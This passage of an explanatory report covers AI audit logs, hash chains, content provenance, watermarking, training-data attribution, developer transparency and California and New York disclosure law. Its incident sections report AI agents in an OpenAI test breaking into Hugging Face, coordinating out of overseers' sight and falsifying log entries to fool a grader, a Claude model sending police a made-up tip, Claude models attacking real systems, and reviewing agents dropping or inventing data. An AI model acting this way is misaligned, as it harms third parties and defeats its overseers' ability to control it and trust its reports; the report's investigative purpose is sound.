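| 5. Decide on a refund | Span 1 | Model's input (40 euros) and output (refund 400 euros) |
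| 6. Send the payment | Span 1 | 400 euros, the bank's confirmation |

The customer received ten times the correct amount. An investigator can see from the table that the database returned the right price, the bank did as instructed, and the extra zero first appeared in span 5. If the investigator had only the bank statement, they would have as much reason to suspect the database or the payment software as the model. But the table doesn't show why the model wrote 400.

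Naik and colleagues point out that logging alone doesn't stop an agent from doing anything. They present a product, Traccia, that collects spans, checks them against an organisation's policies and turns them into evidence of compliance with Articles 12 and 19, among others. They make the product, so their view that its records meet the Act's requirements is not independent.

### Showing that nobody changed the log

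A company under investigation might be tempted to edit its log. Traccia guards against this with hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, and even a tiny change to the data gives a different one. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function. A toy version shows how this works. Let H multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. The lender logs three numbers: 2 missed payments, version 4 of the rule and a score of 23. Starting from 0, the hashes are 2, then 7 × 2 + 4 = 18, then 7 × 18 + 23 = 149, which leaves 49. If somebody later changes the 2 to a 0, the hashes become 0, 4 and 51. The last one no longer matches, although the last entry is the same as before.

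If a hash has only two digits, a cheat could easily find another set of entries that ends in 49. Traccia uses SHA-256, a standard function that produces 64-character hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same hash.

The lender could still change the 2, recompute the whole chain and present 51 as the original result. To prevent this, it has to regularly give the latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as an auditor. The auditor only has to remember that the chain ended in 49 on a certain day, and doesn't need to see the log.

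A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. If the credit bureau sent the wrong number of missed payments, the chain protects that number as well as it would a correct one.

### Reconstructing what OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI didn't know they were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher work on its premises for six days. Their findings, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), are probably the best public example of what investigators can and can't learn from an agent's records.

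METR had two main sources. The first was a copy of an unauthorised message board the agents had used to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR pieced together its approximately 1.2 million entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and reasoning trace of a single agent run.

The two sources were most useful together because METR could take a message from the board, find the agent that wrote it and see what other agents did after reading it. It found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The first message on the main board dated from 8 July, the attack grew rapidly on 11 July, and activity fell sharply after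 many of the runs ended early on 12 July.

METR could also follow instructions from one agent to another. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, 9 agents had at some point received work that could be traced back to a single coordinating agent. Someone reading the transcripts one at a time might have seen hundreds of agents misbehaving separately and missed the coordination between them.

The records had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. METR never found out why so many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

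To see how much was missing from its dataset, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, so METR thinks it had a bit over 90% of what the agents did there. Agents had also exchanged some messages elsewhere.

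These figures describe the third set of data OpenAI gave METR access to. On its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The larger set led METR to expand and revise its report significantly. An outside investigator who gets only one small selection may never learn what it left out.

At least 96 transcripts, or more than 7%, contained entries about tool use that the agents had deliberately falsified. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool an automated grader that they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. All the falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed more convincing ones.

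A hash chain would not have solved this problem, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. A more useful approach is to record actions from a place the agent can't reach and compare the result with someone else's records. METR could make that comparison on one point. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts matched that report.

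Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so METR had AI agents read most of them, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the agents under investigation. METR didn't notice the reviewing agents lying, but wasn't confident that it would have.

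OpenAI also decided which period METR would examine. OpenAI researchers said that agents had been using improvised message boards since at least May, and agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. It also did not cover how training had produced this behaviour.

### The tip that nobody noticed

Another incident that month needed little reconstruction. On 18 July, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model said it had seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website had given no description.

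Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the message in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. The police called the delay unacceptable.

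The evidence had been in both the police's and Anthropic's records all along. The instructions to the model had also survived, and they help to assign responsibility. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms. That omission was Anthropic's mistake, though it hardly explains why the model made up a sighting.

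*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the effects of this and similar cases as minimal. Anthropic was also slow to find more serious cases. Earlier in the year, it searched about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude had attacked real computer systems. It found three incidents but missed a fourth because its AI-run search overlooked a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and no other incidents as serious turned up.

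The missed incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum under Article 19, might no longer have had the evidence. Article 19 covers high-risk systems, so it wouldn't necessarily apply to a test of this kind. Six months looks short for actions that go unnoticed at the time, though it is enough for an accident that is noticed immediately.

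### From what happened to why

Anthropic first explained these attacks in July, saying that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. The models' reasoning traces regularly described the real internet as simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own words.

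The company had tested the explanation by restarting Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, after editing the evidence the model saw. If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, clearer signs that the target was real should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

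Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model the same tool results without the rest of the run, and the copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that during the attack the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with its task. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was real, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

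This experiment gives a counterfactual explanation of what the model did, which is better evidence about causes than any transcript. But it requires the original model as well as the log. METR couldn't run it on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident. OpenAI's decision was reasonable, but it meant that METR had to rely largely on what the agents had written about their own motives.

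Even with both the log and the model, Anthropic could only partly explain what happened. When it studied the model's internal activity, it found only weak evidence that the model's statements might not match its internal state. It also looked for a single root cause in the training and found none. The experiments can support a claim like "clearer warnings would not have stopped it", but they don't fully explain how the model came to be that way.

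### Signed histories for pictures and files

Someone who finds a picture online usually has no log of how it was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for attaching that history to the file itself.

The program that creates a picture writes a short statement of what made it, when, and whether AI was involved. It adds a hash of the picture to the statement and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the statement, and if they alter the statement, the signature check fails. An editing program that follows the standard adds its own signed statement that refers to the earlier one, which builds a history of the edits.

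This works well as long as everyone cooperates. A screenshot creates a new file without the history, and many websites strip such data from uploaded pictures, so a missing signature is not evidence that a picture is either fake or genuine. A valid signature proves who vouched for the file, but the signer may be wrong or dishonest. For example, a camera could correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture.

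### Watermarks in the words

A watermark is part of the content, so copying the text or picture doesn't remove it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues explained a simple method for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each word, a program uses the previous word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into marked and unmarked words. It then slightly raises the scores of the marked ones. The model still writes sensible sentences, but marked words appear more often than they would by chance. (The method really works on tokens, the words and parts of words that a model writes.)

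A detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the marked words. It then computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of words, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the marked list and g is the number of marked words in the text. The top of the fraction is the surplus over what chance would produce, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose a text has 200 words, half of the vocabulary is marked and the detector finds 130 marked words. Then

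z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Fewer than one in 50,000 texts without the watermark would score this high by chance, which is strong evidence about a single text. But a university that checked a million essays with a threshold of 4 should still expect about 30 false alarms.

The method is less reliable for short texts. In a text of 20 words, the same share of marked words (13 out of 20) gives a z of only 1.3. The method also needs some freedom in the choice of words. If a user asks for the capital of France, or for a line of computer code that can be written in only one way, the program can't favour marked words without making the answer wrong.

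Editing weakens the mark quickly. Suppose somebody replaces 60 non-adjacent words in the 200-word text. Each new word has only a 50% chance of being on the marked list, and so does the unchanged word after it, because its list depended on the word that was replaced. The other 80 words keep the original rate of 65%, which gives 52 marked words, and the 120 affected words give another 60. The total is 112, and z falls to 1.7, a score that about one in 20 ordinary texts would reach. At the same rate of editing, the text would have to be about 1,200 words long for z to return to 4.2.

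In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer's team had people and other language models rewrite watermarked text. After people heavily rewrote the text, the detector needed an average of 800 tokens to identify the watermark with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. A detector may therefore still find the watermark in a rewritten essay, but probably not in a rewritten text as short as a social media post.

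Pictures have more room for a watermark, because a program can spread it over millions of pixels, and many such watermarks survive cropping and compression. They are much less secure against deliberate removal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), found that an AI model could redraw a picture so that it looked almost the same but no longer carried a detectable watermark.

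Watermarking can work on a large scale when a developer controls the service. Google DeepMind tried a text watermark called SynthID on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot and found no loss of quality in users' ratings. But a detector for Gemini's watermark can't recognise text from another company's model, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip the step that adds the watermark.

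### What the EU demands

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output in a form that machines can read and detect. The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest for human readers. The Act exempts such text if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People must also be told when they are talking to a chatbot. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market.

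The Code of Practice, published in June 2026, sets out practical steps for meeting these duties. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026), it has four commitments for providers, on marking and detection, and four for deployers, on labelling, plus a set of official EU icons. A first draft from December 2025 had asked providers to combine signed data in the file with an invisible watermark, since neither was enough alone. A screenshot removes the signed data but usually leaves the watermark, while the signed data can include details that don't fit in a watermark.

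The Code is voluntary, but once the EU's AI Office and AI Board have approved it, signatories can use it to demonstrate that they comply. A company that doesn't sign has to show a national authority that its own measures are adequate.

Providers can't promise that a mark will survive a determined editor, and the Act only requires marking to be robust "as far as technically feasible". Article 50 should therefore help people identify AI content from those who don't try to hide it. It will do less against fraudsters, who can remove the marks or use a model that never adds them.

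### Matching an output to training documents

Even a perfect watermark can only link a text to a model. It cannot show whether the model learned a sentence from a particular book, which an author who recognises the sentence may want to know.

If the training data are available, a program can search them for wording that matches a model's output. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI presented in 2025, does this for the institute's open OLMo models. It finds long stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the matching documents within seconds, even though the data contain trillions of tokens.

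A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model got them from that document. A common phrase may appear in thousands of other documents, and the model might have produced it without seeing any of them. The team warns against treating matches as causes. The search also misses documents from which the model learned an idea expressed in different words.

Influence functions come closer to showing which training documents caused an answer. They estimate how much the answer's probability would change if a document had appeared in the training data one more time. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). For the larger models, the most influential documents often shared a theme with the answer rather than its wording, so a word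 search would have missed them. However, the results are approximations, and checking them directly requires retraining the model.

Some chatbots search the web while they answer, which should make attribution easier because they have just fetched the pages. But Kochetkov cites research in which leading chatbots of this kind gave no source in more than 30% of their answers, and other work that blames design choices as well as technical limits. When a model learned a text in training, the text's author depends even more on the developer, because outsiders can't search unpublished training data.

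## What do AI developers choose to reveal, and why?

Authors who want to know whether a model learned from their books and customers who want to know how often it failed its safety tests both depend on what the developer decides to reveal. Developers disclose some things much more readily than others. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on their openness. All 13 published their terms of use and a log of changes to their models, but none adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with the tests they used. This overlap matters because a model can do well on a test if it has already seen the answers.

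AI developers withhold some information, although economists have argued that companies should end up voluntarily revealing almost everything. The reasons this argument fails for AI developers help explain what they withhold.

### Five choices

A developer that discloses something has to choose what to reveal, to whom, when, in how much detail and in what form. All five choices apply to compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Outsiders want this figure because it would help them judge whether AI is improving through more hardware, which takes time to build, or through better methods, which could advance much faster.

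According to *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026), companies know how much compute they use because they have to report it to regulators, but they have chosen not to publish it for the leading models. Outside estimates can be off by a factor of 30, and for most leading models of the past year nobody outside the companies has even a rough estimate.

The level of detail a company discloses can change from year to year. In 2024, Meta disclosed that it had used 16,000 chips of a named type. In 2025, for a newer model, it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number of chips. A company could also delay publishing such figures until they are less useful to competitors. It could publish them in a table with the same units every year, or mention them once in a blog post.

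Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) have spent decades on corporate reporting about climate change and human rights. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, they prefer regular reports with consistent methods and categories, so that readers can compare companies and years. They think an AI company should first decide who a report is for. Investors, for example, need to know about financial risks, and governments about effects on society. A table of benchmark scores may be useful to researchers but means little to either group.

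### From model cards to threat reports

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, as documents of a page or two that describe what a model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. Chatbot developers later moved to longer system cards, because a chatbot's behaviour also depends on the filters and other software around the model.

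Developers can cover a topic in detail in one system card and say much less about it in a later one. In the card for GPT-4, OpenAI described how reviewers and automated classifiers detected misuse, and how it warned, suspended or banned users. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the card for the later model o3, where OpenAI mentioned that the model could refuse to generate an image if the request might violate its policies. The cards are also hard to compare across companies. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* presents them as trading cards to help readers find missing information.

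While a system card describes a finished product, a safety framework states which dangerous abilities a developer promises to test for in future models and what it will do if it finds them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published such a framework since a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. The frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but the EU and California now have rules about them.

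Threat reports describe how people misuse AI models after release. In September 2026 Anthropic described cases it had disrupted, including a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Such reports can help governments and other developers recognise similar attempts. They also show the company catching wrongdoers, but outsiders can't tell from them how many it missed.

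### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why a seller might reveal even mediocre quality. Suppose firms' product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect.

If buyers at first assume a silent firm is average, they rate it 50. Every firm above 50 then gains by disclosing. Once those firms have disclosed, only firms between 0 and 50 are silent, so buyers should rate a silent firm 25. Firms between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing too, which lowers the rating of silent firms to 12.5. After a few more rounds, every firm except the worst has a reason to disclose. Economists call this unraveling. Firms don't have to go through the rounds, because they can work out in advance where the process ends.

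If AI developers were in this position, nobody would need to force them to publish their safety tests. Customers would assume the worst about any missing result, so every developer except the worst would publish its results to correct that assumption.

### Why silence survives

Disclosure usually has a drawback for the firm. Suppose it reduces a firm's value by 10 points, and let t be the quality at which a firm does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. That firm gets t − 10 if it discloses. If it stays silent, buyers value it as an average firm between 0 and t, which is t/2 if quality is evenly spread. The two are equal when t = 20, so firms below 20 stay silent. For an AI developer, the main drawback is probably that competitors or opposing lawyers could use the information against it.

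In 1985 Ronald Dye considered a firm that may have no evidence to disclose. Suppose buyers know that half of all firms never tested their product, but not which ones. These firms have an average quality of 50 and have to stay silent, so a firm with a bad result can hide among them. For every 100 firms without evidence, t firms are hiding a result below t. The average quality of all silent firms has to equal t, or a firm at that level would be better off switching:

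(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t) = t

The threshold is about 41. Tested firms below it withhold their results, and buyers can't punish them without also punishing untested firms. If disclosure also costs 10, the threshold rises to about 52, so more than half of tested firms withhold their results.

Some buyers also fail to draw the right conclusion from a firm's silence. If half of buyers still treat a silent firm as average, firms scoring below about 33 are better off saying nothing.

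| Assumption | Firms that stay silent | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and all buyers reason correctly | Only the worst | 0 |
| Disclosure costs 10 | Below 20 | 10 |
| Half of firms have no evidence | Those without evidence, and tested firms below 41 | 41 |
| Both of these obstacles together | Those without evidence, and tested firms below 52 | 42 |
| Half of buyers treat silence as average | Below 33 | 33 |

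All of these cases assume that firms can prove what they disclose. If nobody can check, a firm of quality 10 can claim a quality of 90, buyers learn to ignore these claims, and a firm whose quality really is 90 gains nothing by disclosing it. Many statements in AI documentation are hard to check. Only two of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their tests of a model's capabilities, and only IBM did so for tests of a model's risks.

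The argument also assumes that all readers want the same thing. A detailed list of training data might please a customer and give a copyright lawyer grounds to sue. If the developer withholds the list, the customer can't infer that the model is bad, because the developer of an excellent model might also fear a lawsuit.

### Scoring 100 kinds of openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure what developers disclose about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Its 2025 edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and compute, 30 concern the model's properties, risks and release, and 36 concern how people use it and what effects that has.

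Two researchers independently scored each company 0 or 1 on each indicator. They agreed in 89% of cases and discussed the rest. The companies could then respond to the draft scores, and many corrected or added to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. The final score is the number of indicators a company satisfied.

The scores are easy to understand, but they give every indicator the same weight. A company gets as much credit for naming its cloud provider as for publishing its risk tests. It can also earn some points without supplying the information, for example by explaining that only its cloud provider knows how much energy the training used. The scorers judge whether a statement answers the question, but they don't audit the company to check that the statement is true.

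The average score in 2025 was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies revealed least about training data properties such as size and mix of languages, satisfying 15% of the indicators on average. They also scored poorly on usage data (25%), compute (26%) and the model's impact (29%). They scored much higher on their rules for acceptable use (69%), which help protect the company if a user breaks them.

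Business customers seem to get developers to reveal more than consumers do. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for those that serve both markets and about 23 for the two that serve mainly consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of its risks, so it asks about training data and testing before it buys. This roughly fits the unraveling argument, since these customers are the most likely to be suspicious when a developer stays silent. With only 13 companies, though, the pattern could easily have other causes.

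Scores also depend heavily on the choice of indicators. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for, and the average was 64%. Two of OpenAI's open models scored 74%, while OpenAI got only 35 on the Index for its closed model o3.

### Have developers become more secretive?

The Index's average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, the latest edition as of early December 2026. Much of the 17-point fall comes from changes in the Index, so the fall alone doesn't show that developers became much more secretive.

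Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. The researchers made several others stricter. For example, a company could no longer get credit for describing a language model as capable of "text generation". They also added four companies, which all scored below the average.

Nine companies appeared in both editions. IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs each fell by less than 10 points, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. On average, the nine companies' scores fell by 5 or 6 points, about a third of the headline figure.

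Even that comparison is imperfect, because the companies faced different questions in the two years. All nine wrote their own reports in 2024, but the Index team wrote the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral from public sources. Companies whose reports the team wrote scored on average about half as much as those that wrote their own, partly because a company can use its report to publish something new. Some of Mistral's fall may therefore reflect less cooperation with the Index rather than less public information. The lack of cooperation is still evidence of how willing companies are to disclose information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024 and only 30% in 2025.

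Some of the declines in disclosure are real regardless of how disclosure is scored. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. Neither company gave the equivalent information for its newer model in 2025.

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied the same 24 indicators from the Index to 41 releases of models with downloadable weights, and compared each release with the one before it in its family. Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Developers lost credit for an indicator 38 times and gained it 28 times, so the average score fell by less than half a point out of 24.

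The decline is slow, but some losses don't show up in the totals. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, both scored 17, although OLMo 3 gained three indicators and lost three others. Meta named the sources of Llama 1's training data and the share of each. Its reports on later versions gave no such breakdown, even when they explained more about how Meta had processed the data. The study leaves out closed models such as Claude and Gemini, so it can't show whether their developers have become more secretive.

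A developer can release a model's weights without revealing much about how it made the model. Islam and Zaman found that releases offering little more than weights scored at most 10 out of 24, while projects that also shared their training code and data, or enough to reproduce them, scored at least 14. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

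### The reasons developers give

Some of the companies that the Index team contacted for the 2025 edition declined to take part. One said that it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said that it was too busy.

Of the companies the team scored, Google gave the most specific reasons for withholding information. It argued that details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful material in that data, and that compute figures could help competitors work out its methods. It considered the total cost of a model highly confidential. For environmental effects, it cited the lack of a standard way to measure them. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence explanation for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it didn't disclose information on 33 indicators.

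Most of these reasons fit the economists' exceptions. Disclosure is costly when it reveals trade secrets, and a company that has never measured its environmental impact has no evidence to disclose. Wan and colleagues add two motives that companies are less likely to mention. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to reveal training data, and published evidence of a model's dangers could help someone sue the developer.

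IBM's openness shows that a company can reveal all this and stay in business. It published the cost of its model, about 10 million dollars, of which 4 million went to data processing. But the model was fairly small, and IBM's methods are probably worth less to rivals than Google's or Anthropic's. Its example is therefore stronger evidence that disclosure is practical than that it wouldn't give away valuable secrets.

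Of the reasons developers give for withholding information, security is the hardest for an outsider to assess, because explaining the danger in detail may increase it. Encouragingly, Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that disclosure, though both cite security when they withhold other information.

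### Telling caution from show

Critics suspect that some disclosure is mainly for show, and that companies publish long documents and statements of principle while withholding whatever might count against them. Ritchie contrasts OpenAI's promise to be "extremely transparent" with the missing compute figures, which the company could publish in a day. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei, the company's chief executive, admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

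A company protecting the public and a company protecting its reputation may leave out the same paragraph, so a single omission isn't enough to identify the motive. But the two motives should produce different patterns over many disclosures.

A company that publishes to improve its image should reveal good news more readily than bad. In the 2025 Index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, while only 4 tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Trade secrecy hardly explains this difference, because a safety test result reveals no more about a company's methods than a maths test result. However, some of the other nine companies may never have run proper risk tests, in which case their fault would be poor testing rather than concealment. Only someone with access to their internal records could tell the difference.

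Revisions to safety frameworks are a better test of what developers choose to reveal, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. To measure how quietly companies make such changes, Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and checked whether someone reading the company's own account would learn of each important change.

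By Zhu's strict standard, companies failed to identify 64% of the important changes. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention counts, such as naming the type of commitment without saying whether it became weaker or stronger. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. By the strict standard, companies did not announce 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

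One would expect this difference from companies that want to look good. Carelessness alone should leave both kinds of change unannounced equally often, unless weakenings tend to be smaller edits that are easier to overlook. But a company that cared only about its image would be unlikely to leave half of its improvements unannounced, so carelessness probably explains a good deal of the silence too. The percentages also depend on many close judgements. A system built on Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding, no second person coded the changes independently, and a commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counted as weakened.

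Another test is whether a company will show the withheld material to someone who must keep it confidential. A company that worries only about competitors or attackers should have little objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. This counts in the company's favour, though how much depends on what the evaluators may see and publish.

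The timing of disclosure can also help readers infer why a company withholds information. A compute figure loses much of its value to competitors as the model ages, so a company that withholds it as a trade secret could promise to publish it after two years. A company could also announce, before testing a model, which results it will publish. If a result were then missing, readers would know that it was bad or that the company had broken its promise, and the company couldn't pass for one that had never run the test.

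A company can disclose changes to one document well and to another badly. Anthropic has published a full marked-up comparison for every revision of its main safety framework since version 2.2, and Zhu found no other developer that does this. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, with a list of changes covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But the site that hosts this framework no longer has the first three versions, so readers can't check the list against them.

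## What must frontier developers disclose by law?

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic has a compliance framework for this reason. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has rules for a wider range of models. Each law requires developers to disclose some information publicly and some only to officials.

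### What California requires, and who receives it

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large frontier developers, which also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, have the heaviest duties.

The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control. The law doesn't cover harms such as a model unfairly refusing thousands of loans.

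| Recipient | Information | Deadline | Who must provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Safety framework | Changes within 30 days | Large frontier developers |
| The public | Report on a new model | At or before release | All frontier developers, with risk results only from large ones |
| Office of Emergency Services | Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers |
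| Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | All frontier developers |
| Police or another suitable authority | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | All frontier developers |

In the framework, a developer must describe how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does about it, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects model weights from theft. The developer chooses the danger thresholds and safeguards itself, but the law then requires it to comply with what it wrote.

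The developer can still change the promise, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification. Many of the quiet weakenings that Zhu found in safety frameworks would therefore break the law if a large developer made them in California today. However, the law doesn't require the developer to publish a marked-up comparison or keep old versions online.

The release report can be part of a system card. Every frontier developer must state basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or their compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

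The public can't see companies' summaries of risks from internal use or their incident reports, because both are exempt from California's public records law. The risk summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will issue anonymised yearly summaries of incidents, as National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains.

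Employees can also give the state information. A developer may not punish staff who work on these risks for telling the attorney general about a substantial public danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous way to report problems internally.

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Only large frontier developers face this penalty, although smaller ones also have to publish release reports and report incidents.

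### The redaction rule

Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 only if this is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify the redactions in the published version, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

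Suppose a developer tests whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and finds that it gives useful help with 3 of 10 laboratory steps. Naming the steps might tell a terrorist what to ask. The developer could black out the names of the steps and note that it did so to protect public safety, and readers would still learn that the model helped with three of them.

If the developer also blacked out the number and called it a trade secret, readers would at least know that it had run the test and got a result. The attorney general could later demand the full text and dispute the trade secret claim.

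The rule thus permits strategic disclosure but leaves a record of it, which is useful only if someone checks it. Developers don't need approval before making a redaction, and they keep the unredacted text instead of sending it to the state.

A developer could also leave out a result more easily by summarizing it vaguely. The law requires only summaries of the assessments and their results, so the developer could write that the model "showed some ability in this area" without giving the number. Because it redacted nothing, it wouldn't have to give readers a note, and the five-year rule wouldn't apply. A summary vague enough to mislead would break a different part of the law, but an outsider would have trouble noticing.

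### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Late amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Phillips-Robins and Singer call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful" in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026). For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Developers' duties under the act begin in January 2027.

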